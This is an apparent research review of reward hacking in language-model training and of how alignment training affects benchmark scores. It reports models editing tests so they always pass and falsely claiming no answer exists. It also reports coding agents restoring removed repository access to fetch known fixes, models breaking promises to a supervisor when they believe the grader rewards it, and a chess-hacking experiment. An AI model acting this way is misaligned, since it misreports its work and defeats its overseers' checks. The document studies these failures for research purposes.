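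The results changed when the researchers added supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Those few were enough to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning alone, start cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and reach a final cheating rate of 96%. Qwen3-8B also came to cheat heavily, though more slowly, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated.

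Cheating displaced honest solving. The true reward stopped rising when the cheating began in the two models that had learned to cheat without the examples, and it fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In one attempt, the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, which can be done with 83 − 96/6 − 10. It wrote that it had found no valid expression and replaced the test with one that always passes.

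Khalifa and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed the cheating examples and repeated the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the same model and the same exploitable reward. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model's true reward rose to about 0.78, the highest of any condition they compared on that model. The cheating examples were a tiny share of the total, but they determined whether the model learned to solve the tasks well or to cheat habitually.

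Another experiment suggests that some honest ability can survive heavy cheating. The researchers described the loophole to the model during training, then left out the description when testing it. The model cheated almost every time with the description and almost never without it. Its true reward dropped early in training and later partly recovered, so the cheating evidently did some harm.

The cheating also spread to other programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested three models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 3% before this training to 38% after reinforcement learning, and for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3% after supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning raised it to 17%. Another language model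 judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

On these problems, the models cheated by writing programs that fit only the visible examples, rather than by replacing the test. One problem asked for the largest number below n that divides n evenly, and the visible tests used only 3 and 7. Both are prime, so the correct answer was 1 each time, and the model submitted a program that always returned 1. The cheating rates leave out every solution that failed the visible tests, so they don't show whether the models had become better or worse at programming.

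### Looking up the fix

A larger example is the training of Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. Alibaba's AI team, Qwen (2026), trained a specialist version to fix bugs in real software projects. Many of the training tasks came from past changes on the code-hosting website GitHub, so the correct fixes were already public. The team removed information pointing to later versions of the project from each local copy.

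In the later stages of reinforcement learning, the agents found ways around this precaution. Some reconnected the local copy to GitHub, and others downloaded the project again or retrieved its history with general download tools. Cutting off the internet would have stopped them, but agents need it to read documentation and install software. The team instead blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a keyword for network access, and told the agent it was prohibited. After inspecting the agents' work by hand, the team concluded that the block had effectively eliminated the cheating.

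Qwen plotted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, against training steps with and without the block. The unblocked curve measures skill poorly because downloaded fixes count the same as original ones. Suppose an agent can fix 60% of the bugs itself and looks up the answer to 20% of them, half of which it could have fixed anyway. It scores 70%. If lookups then grow to 40% of the bugs, with half still within its ability, the score rises to 80% even though the agent is no better at fixing bugs. A developer could measure how much lookups add to the score by retesting the same agent with the block on.

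Still, the lookups required some competence. An agent had to recognize that the answer existed elsewhere, work out where, and restore a connection that the developers had removed. Programmers use the same commands for legitimate work, so learning them probably helped the agents with both programming and cheating. According to Qwen, the agents learned these exploits as they became more capable.

The training run with the block is better evidence of genuine skill. The agent's average number of steps per task rose from 50 to 130, which Qwen describes as the emergence of long-horizon coding ability. The released model, which combines this specialist with several others, scored about 71% on SWE-bench Verified with standard protections against leaked fixes. These figures show that a developer can close an exploit and still get a strong model, but not how much skill an agent would have gained if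 the exploit had stayed open.

### Following the grader

A model can also learn to seek a high score from its grader (whatever assigns the score) without using any particular exploit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

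To measure this tendency, the researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The *grader gap* is the first copy's rate of writing list comprehensions minus the second's, so rates of 90% and 20% give a gap of 70 points. A model that followed the developer's preference instead would have a negative gap.

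Testing two copies of a model with opposite beliefs helps rule out simpler explanations. A single model might write more list comprehensions just because it had recently read so much about them, or because it assumed the user wanted them too. In the paired test, both copies read about both styles, and the grader always disagrees with another authority.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints (versions saved at different stages) from a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed closer to zero.

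In a second test, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a coding task. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% when they implied that it rewards honesty. The rates for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

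When the late checkpoint believed that honesty would be rewarded, it kept its promise more often than the earlier checkpoint did, so the result is hard to explain as a general decline. But this also means that good behavior in a test may depend on what the model thinks the test rewards.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to hack their rewards. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training increased the grader gap from 33 points to 86. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5, which Redwood also thought had learned the hacking less thoroughly.

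The grader gap measures what a model responds to, not the model's skill. The o3 run was meant to improve capabilities, so the later checkpoints were probably more capable, but a growing gap is not evidence of that. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can also occur separately. For example, a model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering what the grader wants.

### When random rewards raise scores

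Some models have improved on benchmarks after training on rewards that contained no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark. The table shows how much each reward raised that score.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
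|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Chance (a 50% probability for every answer) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward is useless, but a model can't exploit it, because every answer has the same chance of earning it. Here, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers both raised accuracy, whereas the theory of pass-or-fail verifiers described earlier predicts that the first will leave accuracy unchanged and the second will lower it.

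Shao and colleagues argue that training brought out a useful habit the model already had. Before this training, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in up to 95.6% of its answers. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that change alone would have produced nearly half of the observed gain, raising the overall score to about 59.5%. Starting every answer with a sentence about using Python raised the score to 64.4% without any training.

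Spurious rewards rarely helped other model families. OLMo and Llama scores stayed roughly flat or fell, and OLMo improved substantially only with correct rewards. Telling Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to use Python lowered its score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so it had no similarly helpful coding habit for training to bring out.

It is less clear how a random reward could reinforce anything. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never stops it from rising. Clipping may therefore favor habits that are already strong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. In their runs with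 the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they turned it off.

A more serious objection is that Qwen's training data already contained the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly despite the missing text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems published after Qwen's release, Qwen reproduced the missing text for none and answered 2% correctly.

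They then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse quickly, as the verifier theory predicts. Shao and colleagues' own results show a similar contrast. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On the 2025 AIME, written after the model's training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

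Chen and colleagues reply that contamination can't be the whole explanation. They also used random rewards to improve QwQ-32B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. The Llama version rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps in a run without clipping, though that run later broke down. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test, did not make similar gains. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, which weakens their reply.

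They also offer a formula to explain why stronger models cope better with random rewards. If n of the G attempts in a batch are correct, random rewards reduce the push toward correct answers by n(G − n)/G on average. In a batch of 16, this reduction is 4 if 8 attempts are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But accurate rewards would have provided a push of exactly the same size, so the average push under random rewards is zero for every model. The formula helps explain why strong models are more stable, but not why they would improve.

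*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memory, tracing them to particular layers of Qwen's network where training appears to activate memorized answers. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in capability. The results are therefore weak evidence that skill can grow under a bad reward. They are more useful as a warning that scores on a familiar benchmark can rise for reasons other than skill. A fair test of any flawed reward needs new problems and more than one model family.

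### When honest work still pays

Whether training favors cheating depends partly on how the average reward for cheating compares with the average reward for honest work. If a model solves a problem honestly with probability q, and an exploit gets an average reward of h, training favors the exploit when h is larger than q. In self-training by majority vote, h is 1, which helps explain the collapses on hard problems.

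Khalifa and colleagues changed this balance by detecting cheating during training and reducing its reward. With a penalty of 0.25, a cheat still earned 0.75, so honest work earned more on average only on puzzles the model could solve more than 75% of the time. With a penalty of 0.75, that threshold fell to 25%. All the penalties they tried brought cheating below 20%, larger ones worked better, and the true reward kept improving. Adding a warning to the prompt during training also suppressed cheating but hurt honest performance. The true reward fell to zero with the stricter warning and settled at about 0.4 with the milder one.

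A model also has to find an exploit before training can reinforce it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploits. Some exploits were as simple as inserting a certain comment. A harder one required the submitted program to alter the inputs the verifier would use to calculate the expected outputs. Each kind worked only on its own verifier, so a model could not use one exploit on every problem.

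Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, tried many versions of reinforcement learning on these problems, mainly with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed verifier's scores and a secure verifier's scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. That gap overstated the cheating, because some honest but buggy programs also passed the flawed tests. The model therefore seems to have learned mostly ordinary programming in that run.

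The lab then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploits and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b each succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked, gpt-oss-20b still cheated in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, failed to find many of the exploits at all.

The contrast with Countdown-Code suggests that varied training problems help preserve skill. In Countdown-Code, the same edit to the test file worked on all 4,000 training puzzles, so once a model had learned that edit, it could stop solving puzzles. With EleutherAI's problems, a model had to find a new exploit for each kind of verifier, and writing correct code was a more general way to earn the reward. But the two experiments also used different models and training data, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

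A capable starting model already earns reward by honest work, so training has good answers to reinforce from the beginning. But greater ability also makes difficult exploits easier to find. In Countdown-Code, the two models that cheated most after fine-tuning on the contaminated examples had 7 and 8 billion parameters, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated less than 20% of the time. Qwen's coding agents likewise found many of their ways to download fixes only late in training, after they had become better programmers.

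## General benchmark scores after alignment training and after training to misbehave

Most of the training runs described so far ended with a test on the trained task and few others. A direct way to check whether a flawed reward reduces general competence is to give the model broad exams before and after training. But a lower score afterwards doesn't show that the flaw caused the drop, because any further training can make a model worse at tasks the training doesn't cover. If the score falls by 5 points, and a control trained on an accurate reward falls by 4, the flaw accounts for only 1 of the 5 points.

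Research on the alignment tax provides figures for that comparison. The rewards used in alignment training match what developers want much more closely than a reward that a model can earn by hard-coding answers. They are still proxies, so the comparison is between less flawed and more flawed rewards. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of the tax to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues.

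### The early record

InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions, and translating French into English. OpenAI reduced these losses by continuing to train the model on general pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Scores improved on every affected test but remained below GPT-3's on reading comprehension and translation. Increasing the KL penalty instead worked less well.

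Anthropic reported in the same year that the tax depended on model size. After RLHF, its small models got worse on many tests, while its models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on questions asked without worked examples and did about as well as before on questions asked with them.

RLHF barely changed the average exam score of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) but made its calibration much worse. The average over a set of exams was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers an 80% probability, about 80% of them are right. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.007 to 0.074.

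*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) discusses the alignment tax and covers work by Lin and colleagues, who treated the tax as a form of forgetting. Lin and colleagues found that averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF preserved more of its old abilities for a given reward than the other remedies they tried. Averaging requires the original weights, so a developer who has kept only the aligned model can't use it.

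### Safety training for reasoning models

Researchers have found much larger losses in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with suitable responses. They tried two sets of responses. Every response in DirectRefusal consists of the same short reasoning and a refusal, while the responses in SafeChain contain long reasoning that varies.

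The model's average score on three reasoning benchmarks was 63.4% before this training. It fell to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain. But DirectRefusal cut harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, while SafeChain cut them only to 30.8%. The ordinary model from which s1.1-32B was built had averaged 40.8% on the benchmarks, so about ten minutes of fine-tuning on refusals more than canceled the gain from learning to reason.

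Ten minutes of training on refusals probably did not erase the model's knowledge of mathematics. DirectRefusal gave the model 1,000 examples of thinking briefly in one fixed way, and a reasoning model that stops thinking at length will score much like an ordinary model. If the model only stopped thinking at length, a few worked solutions might restore most of its ability.

Some of the smaller differences rest on very few questions. With SafeChain, the score on the 2024 AIME fell from 40% to 30%, a difference of three problems out of 30. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, lost 1 point with SafeChain on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but 15 with DirectRefusal. Huang and colleagues suspect that the SafeChain loss was so small because SafeChain's responses came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled what this model would have written anyway. A third model, LIMO-32B,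 lost 8 points on GPQA with SafeChain and became no safer, with harmful answers at 29.5% before the training and 30.5% after.

Training on mathematics also made a model forget refusals. The training that turned the ordinary model into s1.1-32B contained nothing meant to make it dangerous, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4%. Since training on either mathematics or refusals can evidently weaken the other, such losses are weak evidence of whether the latest round of training had a good aim.

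*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* lists several later attempts to avoid the trade-off. During safety training, one method freezes the weights most critical for reasoning. Another achieved a better trade-off by shortening the reasoning in the safety examples, which suggests that DirectRefusal hurt reasoning because its examples were so alike, not because they were short. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) counts a safety tax only if reasoning performance falls below its level before safety training. Its method fine-tunes a model to reason about safety, selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and then applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

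### Knowledge and obedience

A broad average can hide which abilities a model has lost. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small chat models on 10,000 safety examples, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO, which learns directly from pairs of answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell only from 71.1% to 69.0%. But its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, fell from 67.3% to 43.3%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1 point on MMLU and 12 on IFEval.

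Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to interference between training steps. Each step of safety training changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the model's error on safety examples, and some of that change may increase its error on general tasks. They estimate the directions that matter for general tasks from a few hundred general examples, then remove the part of each safety step that lies along them:

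g′ = g − U(Uᵀg),

where g is the original safety gradient, g′ is the corrected one, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the general directions. If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the only general direction is (1, 0), the corrected gradient is (0, 4). The correction holds only for small changes in the weights, so they re-estimate the directions every few steps.

The table compares this projection with versions of the two older remedies, using results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after both stages of training. StrongREJECT measures how well a model resists harmful requests, and higher scores are safer.

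| Training | StrongREJECT | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Safety training alone | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| With general examples mixed in | 75.7 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| With weights averaged afterwards | 83.3 | 62.1 | 70.2 |
| With gradient projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

Mixing in general examples recovered about two thirds of the lost instruction following but kept less than half of the safety gain. Averaging the weights recovered nearly 80% and kept about 60% of the safety gain. Projection recovered 60% and kept almost 90%. For the Qwen model, projection recovered nearly all of the lost instruction following and made the model slightly safer, though MMLU fell by another 1.5 points. Projection doesn't change the training objective, so much of the original loss must have come from how training moved the weights.

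The same experiments only partly support Anthropic's finding about size. After DPO alone, the IFEval score fell by 29% of its original value in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 4% in the 3-billion model and 2% in the 7-billion model. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the losses were 24%, 6% and 11%, so the largest model lost more than the middle one.

### Alignment training with little or no tax

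Developers can also start alignment earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. On questions about topics these documents did not cover, the resulting model chose the misaligned option 6% of the time, compared with 40% for a model trained without them.

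After identical chat training, the model with the added documents averaged 45% on seven benchmarks, and the model without them averaged 49%. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining reduced the loss to about 2 points. Roughly two thirds of the larger loss came from two tests, one on school science and one on everyday physical reasoning, while MMLU fell by 2 points. A single pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU hours, so the researchers could not repeat it, and some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Their main comparison of capabilities also omits a model they pretrained on documents about misaligned AI systems, which would have been an ideal counterpart here.

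In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found no loss of capability when they replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risk. The control had the same starting point and amount of computation but used only the usual data. The model trained on beneficial traits scored 4.7 points higher than the control on GPQA and 7.1 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering. It also scored higher on competition mathematics and instruction following, but by margins that chance could explain.

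However, this comparison isolates only the effect of the 5%, so it doesn't show how much the rest of the alignment training lowered scores. The table lists the main measurements in percent and the changes in percentage points.

| Training | Model | Benchmark | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on identical short refusals | s1.1-32B | Average of three reasoning tests | 63.4 | 32.5 | −30.9 |
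| Fine-tuning on long, varied safety reasoning | s1.1-32B | Average of three reasoning tests | 63.4 | 56.3 | −7.1 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO on safety data | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | −2.1 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO on safety data | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | −24.0 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO on safety data | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | −1.4 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO on safety data | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | −12.4 |
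| Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI | 6.9-billion-parameter model | Average of seven tests | 49 | 45 | −4 |
| Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits | OpenAI model | GPQA | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits | OpenAI model | SWE-Bench Pro | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 |

All of this training had roughly the same aim, but the results range from a 31-point loss to a 7-point gain, so something other than the aim must explain most of the variation.

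### Forgetting and distance from the base model

One possible explanation is how far training moves a model from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, on chemistry questions and on using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on whether the model succeeded, with no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of language models with different settings and tested them on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, including MMLU and IFEval.

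Reinforcement learning left the old scores nearly unchanged as performance on the new task rose. With supervised fine-tuning, models reached similar performance on the new task but lost much more of their old abilities, especially after training on mathematics.

To find out why, the researchers ran a much smaller experiment with a simple network that had learned to recognize both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further only on whether a digit was odd or even, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even one. Many different sets of answers were therefore fully correct, some close to the network's original answers and some far from them. When the researchers plotted how much the network forgot about clothing against KL divergence on the digit task, the results followed a single curve, whichever training method they used. A quadratic curve explained 96% of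 the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language-model experiments.

The researchers also tested the explanation directly in the small experiment by calculating which fully correct labels lay closest to the network's original answers and using them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore has no protective effect of its own. It usually keeps the model close to the original because it reinforces answers the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning can train it on answers from elsewhere.

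This fits several of the results above. Identical refusals, which are unlike anything a reasoning model would write, did the most damage, while safety examples from a related DeepSeek model did almost none.

The relationship is weaker than the 96% suggests, though. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between KL divergence and lost performance across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation.

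### What distance implies for a flawed reward

Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded success on the task, so applying their result to exploitable rewards is an inference. Their result suggests that forgetting should depend on how far training moves a model from its starting point, regardless of whether the model learns to do the task honestly or to cheat. If so, a flawed reward would damage general competence only if it moved the model further than an accurate reward would.

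Training on a flawed reward often shouldn't make a model less capable. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and some incorrect ones. Every policy that earns full marks from an accurate suite also earns full marks from this one, as do some policies that cheat. The full-marks policy nearest to the starting model is therefore at least as close as it would be with the accurate suite. If reinforcement learning tends to find the nearest one, training on the flawed suite should cause no more forgetting than training on the accurate one.

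Forgetting may also depend on how often the model cheats. Shenfeld and colleagues relate forgetting to a divergence that weights each answer by the original model's probability instead of the trained model's, so it measures how much less likely training has made the answers the model used to give. If the original model almost never cheats, and the trained model cheats on a share c of its answers but otherwise writes as before, the divergence is −ln(1 − c). This is 0.05 when the model cheats 5% of the time, 0.69 at 50%, 4.6 at 99%, and 6.9 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds over three times as much divergence as going from no cheating to 50%. If forgetting follows this measure, occasional cheating should reduce general competence very little, and most of the danger should come from continuing to train after an exploit has almost completely replaced honest answers.

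Some runs do move a model far from its starting point, because reinforcement learning does not always stop at the nearest policy that earns a high reward. The model that learned to answer 1 to every mathematics problem could have earned a high reward with much smaller changes, for example by keeping the varied solutions it had been writing a few hundred steps earlier. Instead, it stopped writing nearly everything it used to write. Such a model would probably do badly on unrelated exams. By the same reasoning, an accurate reward that moved a model equally far would do about as much damage.

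### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers have also deliberately trained models on bad behavior, usually to study whether it spreads. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned aligned models on code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved in toxic and harmful ways in response to general prompts, most strongly in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, which shows that practice in writing code did not cause it. But these comparisons concern how the models behaved, and a model that gives malicious advice may know as much as it did before.

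A drop in quality can also be the intended result of training. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, its score on HealthBench, which grades answers by physicians' criteria, fell by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained to give bad advice will do badly on this test whether or not it could still give good advice.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues came closer to measuring skill. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three other models on 1,073 short dialogues. In each dialogue, a user requests something, such as a function or an email, and explains how they will grade it. The assistant gives a poor answer that scores well by that measure. For instance, if the user counts polite phrases, the answer is full of them.

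The researchers then had GPT-4.1 play chess through a computer terminal, where it could fake a win by finding a weakness in the chess program and altering the game. The fine-tuned model tried this in 94% of games. But when the prompt explicitly told it to hack, it succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 27% before fine-tuning. On its own, this drop would look like good evidence that learning to cheat makes a model less capable.

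But a control copy trained on similar dialogues with no reward hacking had much the same problem. Taylor and colleagues think the format caused this, because every training example was a single question and answer, while the chess hack takes a series of steps. The training seems to have made the model less competent at long tasks whether or not it taught cheating.

Training and testing in the same format can produce the opposite result. Other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 simulated tasks, each completed with one list of commands. Where these tasks allowed reward hacking, it did only minor harm. After training, the model's rate of successful hacks rose from 28% to 78% on new tasks in the same format, where hacking required causing serious harm and avoiding detection. This rate counts only hacks that worked, so the model had not lost the skill to carry them out. But the rate depends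 on both skill and willingness, and the rise may be mostly due to greater willingness.

Reinforcement learning provides a more direct comparison than chess hacking or simulated tasks, which can't replace a broad exam. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering disguised harmful requests or for hacking coding tasks. The model lost little capability, with only slight dips on GPQA and on IFBench, a test of instruction following.

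### Comparing the losses

In these experiments, models rewarded for misbehavior lost less general competence than reasoning models taught to refuse harmful requests. This doesn't show that bad aims are better for a model's abilities, because the training methods also differed. The largest losses came from supervised fine-tuning on answers that the model would not have written itself, while the slight dips came from reinforcement learning. A fair comparison would use the same method for both aims. Of the experiments above, the chess test comes closest, and its honest and dishonest training had similar effects.

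The lack of a large loss on GPQA and IFBench is still evidence that learning to exploit a reward doesn't directly damage general competence. The small models that trained on their own majority vote, another exploitable reward, also kept or improved their scores on broad tests, though they had not begun to exploit it. These results suggest that training on a flawed reward doesn't quickly make a model less capable. They don't rule out serious losses after much longer training, when the model exploits the reward in almost every answer.

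Fine-tuned models are harder to compare when their training data differs in quality. GPT-4o wrote the poor answers in *School of Reward Hacks*, and training GPT-4.1 on an older model's deliberately bad work may teach it to write carelessly as well as to cheat. Alignment data can also be poor. DirectRefusal, for example, contains 1,000 identical pieces of reasoning. Researchers would need honest and dishonest answers of the same length and variety, from the same source, to separate the effect of the training aim from that of the examples' quality.

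Refusals can also lower a model's score without any loss of knowledge. If a model answers 70% of exam questions correctly and then starts refusing a tenth of all questions at random, its score falls to 63%. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their training raised the refusal rate in everyday conversations from 1.5% to 2.7%. If exam questions drew refusals at the same rate, the increase could lower a score by at most 1.2 points.

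The effect may be much larger in other experiments. Sun and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model then scored 99.9% on StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to harmful requests, but its GPQA score fell from 22.9% to 10.3%. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of 10.3% suggests that the model often failed to choose an answer at all. Safety training makes such failures more likely and training to misbehave probably makes them less likely, so benchmark scores may exaggerate how much capability a model loses when it is trained toward good aims rather than bad ones.

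## Whether more capable frontier models cheat more

Few outsiders have the access to training needed to test a model before and after it, but anyone can compare finished models. If exploiting a reward reduces ability, the models that cheat most should be among the weakest, but if skill and exploitation increase together, they should be among the strongest.

Such comparisons measure task gaming, so they are only indirect evidence about the rewards used in training, which companies seldom disclose.

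### Rates that rise, fall or stay flat

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models by having them break into simulated computer systems to find a hidden string of characters, under rules that limit how they may search. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), researchers had another language model read the records of these tests and flag any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that five models were tested. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

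All five models sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI concluded that a model's training, including its alignment training, substantially affects how much it cheats. But with only five models, a moderate trend in either direction could easily go unnoticed, because a correlation between capability and cheating would have to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

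Two other comparisons found that stronger models generally cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses programming tasks with tests that contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats. In June 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, published an audit of how models solved problems in coding benchmarks. Rogero reports that the exceptions to the trend were Claude models in ImpossibleBench and GPT models in Cursor's audit. Each exception covers a single developer's models, so that developer's training methods may be responsible, as AISI suggested.

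Cursor's auditor, itself a language model, also reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro. It judged that Opus had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out in 63% of the successful attempts. If a model solves 80 of 100 problems but retrieves 63% of its solutions, it has shown that it can solve about 30 on its own. It might have been able to solve any number of the other 50 without retrieving the fix.

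Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite trend. They asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software from scratch, ranging from a small file parser to the core of an operating system. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately, but not the hidden tests, which used the same features in combination. The paper's "reward hacking gap" is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones, so an agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden tests has a gap of 38 points. All the models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but stronger models, as ranked by their MMLU scores, passed more of the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps.

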